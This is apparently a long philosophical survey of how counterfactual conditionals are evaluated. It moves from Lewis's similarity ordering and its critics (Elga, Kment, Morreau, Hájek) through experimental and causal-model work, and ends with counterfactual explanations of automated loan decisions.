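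To make the case that war would follow as strong as he can, Lewis assumes that the button works, the launch system is fully automatic, and nobody can stop the attack. He also assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic, by which he means that any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike throughout time or not exactly alike for any stretch of it.

If our world is deterministic and Nixon never presses the button, any world in which he presses it must either break our laws at some point or differ from ours at every moment. Lewis calls an event that breaks our laws a miracle. It does not break the laws of the world where it happens, because he thinks a law has no exceptions in its own world.

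The standard ordering, Lewis proposes, follows these priorities:

1. It is most important to avoid big, widespread and varied miracles.
2. It is next most important to make the region of space and time in which the facts match ours exactly as large as possible.
3. It is third most important to avoid even small, simple, local miracles.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts has little or no importance, "even in matters that concern us greatly".

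Each priority matters only between worlds that tie on all the priorities above it. Lewis arrived at the list by comparing four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button. We can call them War, Lawful, Fizzle and Erasure.

| World | Miracles | Exact match with our world | After the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | one small | the past until shortly before the button | nuclear war |
| Lawful | none | none at any time | nuclear war |
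| Fizzle | two small | the past until shortly before the button | no war, but many traces |
| Erasure | one small, one big | nearly all of history | no war and no traces |

History in War matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, which is a tiny miracle. He presses the button, the laws hold from then on, and the missiles launch. People have this sort of world in mind when they judge that there would have been a war, so the right ordering must put it closer to ours than the other three are.

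Lawful has no miracles. Nixon presses the button because of earlier events, which have still earlier causes, and so on back through time. By the definition of determinism, Lawful and our world are never exactly alike, even in the remote past. Lawful does better than War on the third priority because it has no miracle, but the second priority takes precedence, and War does better on that because it matches our world's whole past. Lewis thinks this is the right result. If worlds like Lawful were the closest ones, supposing any small change in the present would mean supposing a different past all the way back, and we know far too little about such pasts to tell which counterfactuals would be true.

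Bennett once held that the closest worlds are ones like Lawful, which contain no miracles, as long as the antecedent is compatible with the laws. This rules out worlds where the signal miraculously dies in the wire, and since the launch system is reliable, war still follows. But it also rules out War, and under determinism only worlds with a different past are left. Kment (2006) notes in *Counterfactuals and Explanation* that Bennett later criticized this account.

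Fizzle is the world behind Fine's objection. It is just like War until Nixon has pressed the button, when a second small miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but the future does not match ours exactly, because Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the gin in his bottle is lower, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying the image of his finger is traveling into space. Fizzle and War tie on the first two priorities, because neither contains a big miracle and both match our world exactly until shortly before the button is pressed. Fizzle ranks below War on the third, because it has two small miracles and War has one. For the same reason, a world in which a small miracle leads General Haig to disconnect the button beforehand also ranks below War. The approximate similarity of Fizzle's future to ours could matter only on the fourth priority.

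Erasure avoids this defeat by removing every trace. The signal vanishes, the fingerprint disappears, Nixon's memories change, the wire cools, the tape loses its click, and the light loses its image. Shortly afterwards, the world becomes exactly like ours and stays that way forever. Erasure therefore has far more exact match than War, but it does worse on the first priority, which is to avoid big miracles. Wiping a tape breaks the laws in a different way from changing a memory, and the changes have to happen in many places at once, so together they make a big miracle that no amount of exact match can make up for.

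Lewis's closeness is very different from ordinary resemblance, as the comparison of War with Fizzle shows. Fizzle looks like our world, with the same cities and mostly the same people, and it means much the same to its inhabitants, who go on living in peace. War loses both similarities once the missiles launch, yet it is closer because it has one miracle fewer. Lewis's mature measure weighs how well a world keeps to our laws and how large a region matches ours exactly in its particular facts, rather than how the world looks or what it means to its inhabitants. A fingerprint or a slightly warmer wire is enough to spoil an exact match, and an approximate match counts for little or nothing, even if it includes the survival of civilization.

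Paul Horwich doubted that people think this way. He asked why we would have evolved "such a baroque notion of counterfactual dependence" when we could have used our ordinary notion of similarity. Getting the right verdicts does not answer his question, because Lewis chose the priorities to get them.

### Why the past stays fixed

The priorities do not mention the past or the future. Lewis could have built a difference between them into his account with a simple recipe: copy the actual past until shortly before the antecedent, make the smallest change that lets it come true, and run the laws forward. This recipe gives the same results as the priorities in most everyday cases. But it gives no guidance for "If kangaroos had no tails", which is not about a particular time. It also means the past could never depend on the present, however strange the circumstances. Kment imagines a time machine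 whose owner sets the dial to 1600 and travels to that year. It seems right that if the owner had set the dial to 1500, the machine would have arrived in 1500, and a theory of counterfactuals should allow for this.

Lewis wanted the difference between past and future to come from a feature of our world. A small miracle, such as a few neurons firing in Nixon's brain, is enough to make a world diverge from our history. Making that world match our history exactly again would take a big miracle, because an event leaves so many different traces. The closest worlds therefore share our past but not our future, even though his priorities for ranking similarity treat past and future alike. In a very simple world with a single atom, matching again would be no harder than diverging, and Lewis accepts that the difference between past and future would disappear there.

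Adam Elga denies that returning always takes a big miracle. His argument, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), draws on the physics of how large numbers of particles behave. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 the egg has cooked. It seems true that if she had not cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05. The argument against Lewis then takes four steps:

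1. Take the state of our world at 8:05. Deterministic laws of the usual kind work in both directions, so we can use them to calculate earlier states from this one. The calculation gives our history in reverse. The cooked egg becomes raw, jumps out of the pan and seals itself in its shell.
2. This reversed process needs an enormous number of molecules to move in perfect coordination. Shift a few of them slightly at 8:05 and the coordination is lost. Calculating backwards from the altered state, we find the egg doing what an abandoned egg normally does. It stays in the pan, cools and rots.
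3. Now read this new history forwards. A rotten egg lies in a cold pan, gradually becomes fresh and heats up by itself. This is absurdly unlikely, but it breaks no law.
4. At 8:05, a small miracle shifts the few molecules back into place. From then on, the world is exactly like ours, and Gretta never cracked the egg.

We can call this world Rotten. Lewis wants the closest world to be a different one, Unbroken, in which a small miracle shortly before 8:00 stops Gretta from cracking the egg. Both worlds have one small miracle and no big one. Unbroken matches our world exactly until shortly before 8:00, and Rotten matches it exactly after 8:05. Lewis's priorities give no reason to count Unbroken as closer, and if the future is longer than the past, they make Rotten closer. Either way, the obviously true counterfactual about the cooked egg is false on his account.

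This problem is serious because it arises for an ordinary event under Lewis's own priorities. One possible repair uses entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Our universe began with very low entropy, while calculating Rotten's history backward gives higher and higher entropy the further back we go. If the closest worlds must share our universe's low-entropy beginning, Rotten is excluded. But the ordering then treats the beginning of time as special, and Lewis had hoped to explain the difference between past and future without building that difference into his account.

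### Morgenbesser's coin and Kment's criterion

Sidney Morgenbesser's coin tests the fourth priority. You decline an invitation to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend says, "If you had bet on heads, you would have won." Your friend seems to be right. Suppose the result was a matter of chance, so the coin could have landed tails without a miracle. Suppose also that accepting the bet would have slightly disturbed the air around the coin without affecting the result. Then whichever side came up, the region where the coin lands would not match ours exactly, so only approximate similarity could make heads-worlds closer than tails-worlds. Your friend is right if approximate similarity matters a little, because heads-worlds are then closer, and wrong if it doesn't matter at all, because the two kinds of world tie.

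Lewis could not simply give approximate similarity a little importance, because Tichý and Frank Jackson had described cases that his account seems to get right only if it has none. He left the question open: "Different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why."

Kment's explanation starts from a pair of cases. Bugsy has two fair coin-tossing devices, A and B, which both work by chance. He uses A and the coin lands heads. Most of the people Kment asked agreed that the coin might have landed tails if Bugsy had used B, so it isn't true that it would still have landed heads. Later, Bugsy activates one of the devices and offers you a bet on heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads again. Most of those he asked thought you would have won if you had accepted. Neither case allows an exact match in the region of the toss, so the fourth priority applies to both in the same way.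 The cases differ in what would have caused the result. Your decision about the bet has no influence on the coin, so the same process would have produced the result if you had accepted, but a different process would have produced it if Bugsy had used B.

The same difference also appears where the match is exact, so this does more than refine the fourth priority. Kment shows this with a lottery inside a sealed box. A signal goes to a random device A, which sends it on to either device B or device C. Whichever device receives it draws the winning ticket at random. The signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins. Only the signal that starts the draw and the signal that announces the winner pass between the box and the rest of the world. There is no reason to think ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C. But the world where C also draws ticket 17 is exactly like ours everywhere outside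 the box, for the rest of time, while a world with a different winner soon differs from ours over a vast region. Lewis's second priority therefore favors the world where ticket 17 wins, and wrongly makes "Ticket 17 would still have won" true.

Now suppose you were watching the draw on television far away and had turned down an offer to buy ticket 17. It does seem true that you would have won if you had bought it. Kment concludes that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer only if it has the same causal history in both. Ticket 17's win would have had the same causal history if you had bought the ticket, but not if device C had drawn it.

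Kment later extended the criterion from causes to explanations in general. According to his summary of his book, *Précis of Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, a shared fact counts exactly when everything that helps to explain it in our world is also present in the other world. He kept the idea that laws weigh more than matters of history.

The criterion also handles the Nixon and egg cases. Our world and Fizzle are both at peace after the crucial moment, but our world is at peace partly because Nixon never pressed the button. In Fizzle he did press it, so the shared peace does not make Fizzle any closer. Our world and Rotten both contain a cooked egg at 8:05, but in our world it is there because Gretta cracked it. Rotten has a different past, so the other facts it shares with our future also have different explanations. Unbroken shares our past and its causes, so those facts do count. On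 this view, the past stays fixed because causes come before their effects, and the number of miracles it takes to return to our history no longer matters.

Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, but he cannot do that if we need to know the causes of a fact before we can tell which worlds are closest. Kment accepts this and treats explanation as more basic than counterfactuals, which also gives him an answer to Horwich. Kment thinks that people developed counterfactual reasoning partly to test explanations, as an extension of Mill's method of difference. Someone who reasons about the closest worlds runs an experiment in imagination, so it makes sense to hold fixed the facts that serve as controls.

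The evidence for the criterion is good but limited. It rests on informal questions about a few invented cases, and Kment ends his 2006 paper with examples that his version cannot handle. Still, the lottery is a clear counterexample to Lewis's second priority, and the criterion explains that case and Morgenbesser's coin, which Lewis left unexplained.

### Can the similarities be combined?

All these proposals assume that similarities in several respects can yield a single ordering. Michael Morreau argues in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) that in general they cannot. He uses a voting theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, treating respects of similarity as voters and the things being compared as candidates.

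A small example shows the difficulty. Alfie, Bozo and Coco resemble you in three respects:

| Respect | Most like you | Next | Least like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alfie | Bozo | Coco |
| Second | Bozo | Coco | Alfie |
| Third | Coco | Alfie | Bozo |

If whoever is more like you in most respects is more like you overall, then Alfie can be more like you than Bozo is, Bozo more than Coco, and Coco more than Alfie. In that case, the three can't be ranked by overall similarity to you.

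Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty to every rule that works from orderings alone. Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, state the conditions for worlds:

- A world that is closer to ours in every respect is closer overall.
- Which of two worlds is closer overall depends only on how the various respects order those two.
- The rule works for any combination of orderings.
- No respect is a dictator, which means that no respect always overrules the others.

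With at least three worlds, no rule can meet all four conditions. If we read Lewis's list as strict priorities, it avoids a circular ranking by having a dictator, meaning one criterion that overrides all the others, since a world without a big miracle always ranks as closer than a world with one.

Morreau thinks dictators are unacceptable, and he returns to Caesar in Korea to show why. Suppose we accept that Caesar would have used the atom bomb because we treat modern knowledge of weapons as the most important respect of similarity. We might still think he would also have used some ancient weapons that people have since forgotten. If modern knowledge is a dictator, this cannot be true, because a world with a completely modern Caesar, who has never heard of those weapons, is at least as close as any world where he uses them. Lewis had warned in 1973 that trying too hard for exact similarity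 in one respect leads to excessive differences in another.

Morreau doubts that there are any rates of exchange between similarities, which the obvious alternative of trading them off against one another would need. Suppose that someone who resembles you gains a little weight. Morreau finds it hard to believe that there is even a rough answer to how much closer to yours that person's temperature would have to be to make up for it.

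Kroedel and Huber reply that we can combine similarities if we use amounts as well as orderings. In their example, a department is hiring on the basis of publications. Alice has one book and forty articles, Brenda has no book and forty articles, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. The department hires Alice, but if she had declined, it would have hired Brenda. In a second version, Alice and Brenda have only two articles each, and if Alice had declined, the department would have hired Charlotte. In both versions, Charlotte is more like Alice in books and Brenda is more like Alice in articles. A rule that uses only these orderings must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong at least once. A rule that counts one book as worth more than two articles but fewer than forty gets both cases right.

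They also think that Morreau mistakes a vague rate of exchange between similarities for the absence of one. Suppose that Jones is heavier and much hotter than you. If he gains a kilogram, it is unclear how much he would have to cool to be as similar to you as before. But if he gains a hundred kilograms, cooling by one degree clearly would not be enough. Baldness is vague in the same way. Someone with ten hairs is clearly bald and someone with ten thousand may not be, and the hard cases in between do not make baldness a mystery.

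Morreau proves that the theorem still applies when we measure each respect of similarity numerically on its own scale, with an arbitrary unit and zero point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Kroedel and Huber avoid the theorem by fixing how many articles a book is worth. Their reply is convincing where people have a purpose that sets such a rate, as a hiring department does. Nobody has produced rates for whole worlds, and Morreau is right that somebody would have to find them case by case.

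Lewis's list ranks similarities in strict order of importance, so it doesn't need to say how much of one makes up for a loss of another. Letting the top-ranked similarity override the rest does no harm in the Nixon case, because no amount of exact match should make up for the big miracle in Erasure. But Lewis offered the list only for deterministic laws and the standard ordering. For Caesar in Korea, someone who wants one overall ordering has to decide how much each similarity counts.

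## Objections to relying on the closest worlds

Even if we agreed on how much each similarity counts and had a single ordering of worlds, we would still have to decide whether only the closest worlds matter. Several objections concern that decision, so a better ordering alone would not answer them.

### Antecedents that leave details open

Lewis's antecedent "If I were over seven feet tall" leaves open how far over seven feet he would be, but his ordering of worlds makes it true that he would be under seven feet one inch. Hájek thinks the problem is much wider than height. Antecedents often leave details open, and if only the closest antecedent-worlds count, whatever is true in those worlds settles the details.

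He builds on a case from John Pollock. You leave your coat in a bar. One thief passes it at ten o'clock and another at midnight, and each might have taken it, but neither does. There seems to be no reason to say that if somebody had stolen the coat, it would have been at midnight. But a world with a theft at midnight matches ours exactly for two hours longer than a world with a theft at ten, so Lewis's second priority makes the midnight world closer. Kment's criterion does not help, because the events of those two hours have the same causes in both worlds.

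In Hájek's version, you never clicked your fingers last year. By the same reasoning, if you had clicked them at some time during the year, you would have done it at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, since any earlier click gives up some exact match with our history. Billions of other people did not click their fingers either, and if everyone had done so at some time last year, they would all have clicked at the same instant.

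Defenders of similarity can reply that context decides which differences count. Stalnaker said this about tiny differences in height, and someone who asks about the finger-clicking presumably doesn't care about the hour either. If all the worlds with a click last year are equally close, the absurd sentence is false. This reply works, but it gives up Lewis's second priority, which is to maximize the region of exact match. Hájek points out that Lewis needed less than that. Earlier in the same article, Lewis wrote only that "a lot of" exact match is worth a small miracle.

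### Outcomes that depend on chance

Chance makes the difficulty more general. Take a fair coin that nobody tossed. "If somebody had tossed it, it would have landed heads" should not come out true, so no acceptable ordering can put the heads-worlds closer than the tails-worlds. Hájek turns this into an argument against every account that considers only the closest worlds:

1. Suppose that some antecedent-world is not among the closest.
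2. Suppose also that if the antecedent had been true, there would have been some chance of things turning out as they do in that world.
3. An account that considers only the closest worlds implies that things would not have turned out that way.
4. But if there was a chance of it, we have no right to say that it would not have happened.

The argument doesn't use similarity, so it would apply equally to an ordering of worlds by size or beauty. Hájek makes the same point about the inferences that Lewis used to support his theory. Strengthening the antecedent, transitivity and contraposition would all still fail if we looked at the worlds *least* like ours. The lifeguard example is therefore a reason to rank worlds somehow, but not to rank them by similarity.

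Lewis can treat heads and tails as equally close, but he cannot treat every possible outcome that way. If the laws of nature involve chance, then after Nixon presses the button there is a tiny chance that the signal fades and every trace of it disappears without any law being broken. To keep such worlds from being the closest, Lewis later added that a world is less similar to ours if it contains a "quasi-miracle", a lawful but remarkable coincidence in which chance events appear coordinated.

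Hájek replies that this commits Lewis to the gambler's fallacy. Suppose twenty heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle but nineteen would not. In the closest worlds where an untossed coin lands heads nineteen times in a row, the twentieth toss must land tails. On Lewis's account, then, if the first nineteen tosses had landed heads, the twentieth would have landed tails, even though its chance of landing heads would still have been one half.

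The general argument depends on its fourth step, which some philosophers reject. They hold that there is a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed, but that nobody can discover it. Hájek finds such facts mysterious. When somebody tosses a coin, witnesses can see the result, but nothing that ever happens in our world seems to settle how an untossed coin would have landed.

### Conditional chances in place of similarity

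Hájek proposes replacing the ordering of worlds with probabilities. He thinks of a typical counterfactual as a prediction in which we go back to a time when the antecedent could still have come true, suppose that it did, and predict what would have followed. On his account, "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true if and only if the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before the time that A is about.

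Chance here means objective probability, the kind physicists assign to the decay of an atom, not someone's degree of confidence. The words "not too shortly" rule out abrupt changes, so we are supposed to imagine Nixon walking up to the button, not suddenly lunging for it.

This account handles the earlier cases. Given a toss, the chance of heads was one half, so it is false that the coin would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails. The account also covers counterfactuals that state a probability, so it is true that heads would have been 50 percent probable. Given a theft of the coat, the chance that it happened at midnight was less than 1, so it is also false that the coat would have been stolen at midnight. We can still combine consequents, because an antecedent that makes each of two consequents certain makes them certain together. Strengthening the antecedent still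 fails, because a longer antecedent can require us to use the chances at a different time, when they were different.

The obvious objection is that the account makes most ordinary counterfactuals false. "If I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false because there was a tiny chance that an updraft would hold it up or that somebody would catch it. "If Ann had left, the swimmer would have lived" is false if there was any chance of Ben getting a cramp. Hájek accepts this in his manuscript *Most counterfactuals are false*. He explains that we treat these sentences as true because they are approximately true, just as "France is hexagonal" is close enough for most purposes.

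Hájek's account makes strict truth of little use for explaining why a window broke. Suppose Suzy's rock broke it while Billy was tying his shoes. On this account, "If Suzy had not thrown, the window would have survived" is strictly false, since something else might have broken it. "If Billy had not tied his shoes, the window would have survived" is also false. Only the first is nearly true, so people who want to explain the broken window need the notion of approximate truth to distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

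The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb avoids this by requiring only that the chance of C given A be very high, where what counts as very high depends on context. The sentence about the cup is then true in ordinary conversation, and an engineer who has to rule out every accident can apply a stricter standard. But any fixed standard below 100 percent breaks the rule for combining consequents. Suppose the standard is 99 percent, and a village planned a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner but never held it. "If the village had held the raffle, ticket 1 would have lost" is true, because its chance is 99.9 percent. The same is true of every other ticket. Combining these sentences implies that all the tickets would have lost, but one would certainly have won.

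Context can also raise the standard in the middle of a conversation. Hájek uses this to explain why some approximately true counterfactuals do not sound true. Mentioning an unlikely possibility can make us consider it, just as we do not accept "There were exactly 100 people at the party" when we know there were 98.

Morgenbesser's coin is a harder case for accounts based on chances. You decline to bet on heads, the coin then lands heads, and your friend says you would have won if you had bet. The friend seems to be right, but shortly before you declined, nobody had tossed the coin, and the chance of winning given a bet was one half. So on Hájek's account the remark is false, and not even approximately true. Kment's criterion gets this case right.

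The coat and the finger-clicking are good reasons to give up Lewis's second priority, and the coin shows that the worlds we consider should include every ordinary outcome that had a real chance. These cases are weaker reasons to give up closest worlds altogether, because the replacement either makes most of the counterfactuals we assert false or loses the rule for combining consequents.

### Antecedents with "or"

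"If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false, and nearly everyone Hájek asked agreed. But suppose we are much more likely to visit Rome than Baghdad, so that in the closest world where we are in either city, we are in Rome. The sentence is then true on Lewis's account. Schwarz's *Unspecific antecedents* has a similar example, in which somebody says on a hot summer day, "If it had rained or snowed, the match would have been cancelled." This seems to imply that snow would have led to a cancellation. But on such a day, the closest worlds where it rains or snows are all worlds where it rains, so on Lewis's account the sentence implies nothing about snow.

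These examples suggest a rule called simplification, which says that "If A or B, would C" implies both "If A, would C" and "If B, would C". Lewis cannot simply add the rule to his theory. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, show why with three runners:

1. Suppose it is true that if Alice ran, Charlie would run.
2. "Alice runs" is logically equivalent to "Alice runs, or Alice and Bob run."
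3. If we can replace an antecedent with an equivalent one, it follows that if Alice ran, or Alice and Bob ran, Charlie would run.
4. By simplification, if Alice and Bob ran, Charlie would run.

Yet Charlie may like running with Alice but refuse to run with Bob. The argument therefore permits strengthening the antecedent, an inference Lewis rejected for good reason. To avoid this, we have to restrict simplification or stop treating logically equivalent antecedents as interchangeable.

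A well-known example against simplification concerns the Second World War. Someone might truly say, "If Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis." It does not follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Hájek answers that simplification applies only when each option was a live possibility, and that the sentence about Spain implies that joining the Allies was not one.

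Many linguists instead think that "or" gives the listener two suppositions to test separately. To judge the sentence about Rome and Baghdad, we find the closest worlds where we are in Rome, then the closest worlds where we are in Baghdad, and check that we are in Italy in all of them. Lewis's account still applies to each supposition, and only the treatment of "or" changes. However, Hájek found that most people also reject the claim that we would be in Italy if we were in a great ancient city on a river whose name starts with "Ti". Rome is on the Tiber and Baghdad is on the Tigris, so this claim covers the same cities without using "or". The theory therefore has to apply to phrases like "a city" as well, and some linguists have argued that it does.

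### Two switches and one light

In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2016) tested a prediction that follows from every similarity ordering. They asked people to imagine a long hallway with a light in the middle and a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. Currently both switches are up, so the light is on.

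They collected answers online from 2,299 native speakers of American English and kept those of 1,425. Most of the people they excluded had misjudged a control sentence, "If switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off," which is plainly false. Each participant judged the control and one of the five sentences below, where "A" and "B" are short for "switch A" and "switch B".

| Sentence | Participants | True | False | Indeterminate |
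|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, the light would be off. | 256 | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| If B was down, the light would be off. | 235 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| If A or B was down, the light would be off. | 362 | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off. | 372 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on. | 200 | 22% | 32% | 47% |

If counterfactuals are about the closest worlds, anyone who accepts the first two sentences should accept the fourth. In each of the closest worlds where the switches are not both up, at least one switch is down. If A is down in such a world, no other world where A is down can be closer, because every world where A is down is a world where the switches are not both up. So it is one of the closest worlds where A is down, and the light is off in it by the first sentence. If B is down, the light is off by the second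 sentence. The light is therefore off in all the closest worlds where the switches are not both up, however the worlds are ordered by closeness.

But only 22 percent judged the fourth sentence true. Different people judged different sentences, so we cannot see whether any one person broke the rule. If the groups were alike, though, at least 31 percent of people must accept both of the first two sentences, because 66 and 65 add up to 31 more than 100. At least 31 percent should then accept the fourth. The real shortfall is probably much larger than these 9 points, since someone who accepts the sentence about A has every reason to accept the one about B.

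Ciardelli and colleagues also showed participants a circuit in which the light is on only if both switches are up. For this circuit, 85 percent judged the fourth sentence true, so its complexity alone does not explain why people rejected it for the other circuit.

The third and fourth sentences raise a separate problem. When each switch has only two positions, "A or B is down" is true in exactly the same situations as "A and B are not both up." Yet replacing the first wording with the second reduces the share of "true" answers from 69 percent to 22 percent. The idea that "or" introduces two suppositions explains why the third sentence is as acceptable as the first two, but not why people reject the fourth.

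Ciardelli and colleagues propose that people let the facts an antecedent calls into question vary freely and hold the other facts fixed, rather than looking for the smallest change. "If switch A was down" calls into question only the position of A and whatever depends on it, so B stays up and the light is off. "If the switches were not both up" calls both positions into question, so people also consider the case where both are down, in which the light is on.

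The effect of sentence order fits this idea. Eighty percent of participants accepted the sentence about switch A when they read it before the control sentence about both switches being down, and 53 percent did when they read it after. Reading about both switches apparently led some people to stop holding B fixed. This may also be why Sobel sequences sound worse in reverse.

### A defence of similarity

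Schulz, in *The similarity approach strikes back*, traces the problem to the word "not" rather than to the closest worlds. On her account, the phrase "not both up" gives the listener three suppositions: only A is down, only B is down, and both are down. We then test each one in its own closest worlds. The light is on when both switches are down, so the fourth sentence comes out false even though we used Lewis's method throughout.

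Schulz supported this with an experiment on 51 people. In her version of the hallway, switch A is down, switch B is up and the electricity is not working. Participants judged a sentence saying that the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the two switches were not both up. The switches are already not both up, so only the electricity should change in the closest worlds where the antecedent holds. The light is off in those worlds because the switches are in different positions, so the sentence should be true. The theory of Ciardelli and colleagues makes the same prediction, because nothing in the antecedent conflicts with the actual positions. But 27 people judged the sentence false and only 14 judged it true. As Schulz says, people apparently considered every arrangement that "not both up" allows.

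Romoli and colleagues found further evidence about "not" with a simpler scenario. Twin boys, Arthur and Bill, are trying to balance a see-saw but are both sitting on the left. In one experiment, 200 participants judged "If Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced" true much less often than "If Arthur was on the right, the see-saw would be balanced." They also chose pictures of what things would look like if the antecedent were true. Only 11 percent chose a picture with both boys on the right after reading that one boy was on the right, compared with about half after reading that one boy was not on the left and about three quarters after reading that the boys were not both on the left.

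The see-saw result weakens the case against closest worlds. If people hesitate to accept "If Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced," they do not accept the premises from which the rule derives the sentence about both boys. But Ciardelli and colleagues had found that 60 to 75 percent still judged the first three sentences true in a follow-up that replaced "down" with "not up". However, they had to discard 72 percent of the answers, so the see-saw result is better evidence.

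The defence keeps the closest worlds but gives similarity a smaller role. Once "not both up" makes us consider every arrangement of the switches, we use similarity only to keep everything else, such as the wiring, as it was, and no longer to choose among those arrangements.

The defence may also not be enough. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested a rule called reciprocity, by which "if A, would B", "if B, would A" and "if A, would C" together entail "if B, would C". The rule is valid on Lewis's account because the first two premises imply that the closest A-worlds and the closest B-worlds are the same. Half of the participants judged, in at least one scenario, that the conclusion did not follow. The rule contains neither "or" nor "not", so a theory of those two words does not, on its face, explain the result.

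### Choosing what to hold fixed with a causal model

Ciardelli and colleagues took their account of which facts depend on which from causal models, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed for reasoning about causes. A causal model consists of variables, their actual values, and rules for how some variables determine others. We can draw it as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. To evaluate a counterfactual, we make an intervention, which means setting the antecedent's variable to the required value, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and recalculating only its effects.

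Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, give a small example with three variables. Rain makes Bill carry an umbrella, and rain also makes the streets wet. Today it is dry. If we treat both connections as certain, the model gives these results:

| | Rain | Umbrella | Wet streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | no | no | no |
| We set rain to "yes" | yes | yes | yes |
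| We set umbrella to "yes" | no | yes | no |

If it had rained, Bill would have carried an umbrella and the streets would have been wet. But if Bill had carried an umbrella, it would still have been dry, because setting the umbrella to "yes" in the causal model removes the arrow from rain to the umbrella. If we instead saw him with an umbrella, we would infer that it was probably raining.

The method keeps the actual value of everything that is not an effect of the antecedent, so we don't have to ask whether a world with an umbrella and no rain is more like ours than a world with both. In the hallway, setting A to "down" leaves B up, and by the circuit's rule the light is off. The arrows therefore replace Lewis's similarity between worlds. But someone has to supply the arrows first, so, like Kment's criterion, the method takes causes for granted and can't be used to explain causation through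 counterfactuals, as Lewis wanted. It also has no rule for "not both up", which three settings of the switches would satisfy. Ciardelli and colleagues extended the method to cover such antecedents.

Strict intervention has trouble with counterfactuals that run from effects to causes. When the sprinkler is off and the lawn is dry, "If the lawn were wet, the sprinkler would be on" sounds reasonable. But setting the lawn to "wet" leaves the sprinkler off, so strict intervention makes the sentence false.

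People seem to reason in both ways, depending on the wording. Ciardelli and colleagues describe a study by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado about a rocket with two moving components, A and B, in which A's movement makes B move. Participants were asked whether A would still be moving under different conditions. If something prevented B from moving, 85 percent said yes, but if somebody observed that B was not moving, 78 percent said no.

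### Which facts people keep fixed

Dehghani and colleagues proposed that when people suppose something surprising, they look for a cause that would explain it, change that cause, and leave the others unchanged. The researchers' questions start from a different outcome and ask about its causes. Someone who wants an explanation also starts from a different outcome.

In the first experiment, 58 students at Northwestern University answered questions on a scale from 0 ("definitely no") to 10 ("definitely yes"). They read that when ball A moves, ball C moves 90 percent of the time, and that when ball B moves, ball C moves 10 percent of the time. All three balls had moved. Students asked whether A would have moved if C had not gave an average answer of 3.36, and those asked the same about B gave an average of 6.13. Strict intervention predicts 10 for both, because setting C to "not moving" does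 not change its causes. Instead, the students tended to think A would not have moved, which would better explain why C stayed still.

This result also counts against the philosopher Eric Hiddleston's more cautious revision of the method, which changes causes only when the supposition would otherwise break a causal law. No law rules out A and B moving while C stays still, since neither always moves C, but the students still changed the stronger cause.

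A second experiment, with 36 students, tested how far back the changes go. The captain of an overloaded lifeboat decides to search for a missing child. They find her, and the boat sinks when she gets on board. Students gave an average answer of 4.5 when asked whether the child would have been found if the boat had not sunk, and 6.2 when asked whether the captain would have decided to search. So they were more willing to undo finding the child, which happened just before the sinking, than the captain's earlier decision to search. When the captain searches for a cook as well as a child, the students were slightly more willing to undo finding the cook (6.5) than finding the child (7.0), presumably because a cook weighs more.

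People also find some facts, which psychologists call mutable, easier to imagine being different, regardless of what those facts would explain. Earlier research found that people undo actions more easily than failures to act, and their own actions more easily than other people's. Dehghani and colleagues first asked 12 students to choose the best explanation for a better result in an exam and in a tennis match. For the exam, most chose the explanation that undid an action, and for the match, most chose the one that undid the player's own shot.

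They then asked 69 other students counterfactual questions about the same two stories. In the exam story, you need 99 correct answers out of 100 to get an A. You first circle "true" for the last two questions, then change your answer to question 99. Both answers are wrong, and getting either one right would have been enough for an A. Some students rated whether you would have stuck with your answer to question 100 if you had received an A, and their average was 5.91. Others rated whether, in that case, you would still have changed your answer to question 99, and their average was 4.12. Each mistake lost you one mark, but the students were more willing to undo the one that came from changing an answer.

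The experiments are small, all the participants were students, and many of the averages are near the middle of the scale. An average of 5 could mean that everybody was unsure, or that half the students were sure of one answer and half of the other. But the averages for questions that went from effect to cause were well below the 10 that strict intervention predicts. The exam result is also hard to explain by the size of the change, because undoing either mistake means changing one mark on the page.

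## Explaining a machine's decision by the smallest change that reverses it

A bank may use a computer program to decide who gets a loan, and its staff may be unable to say how the program reached a particular decision. Such programs learn from past cases and can store what they learn as millions of numbers that would mean nothing to an applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that the bank could still explain the decision by saying which facts about the applicant would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the paper's example, a bank turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and says, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

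They wrote while lawyers were debating whether the European Union's new data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that the law created no binding right, but that companies should offer counterfactuals anyway, because these could help people understand a decision, challenge it, or get a better one next time.

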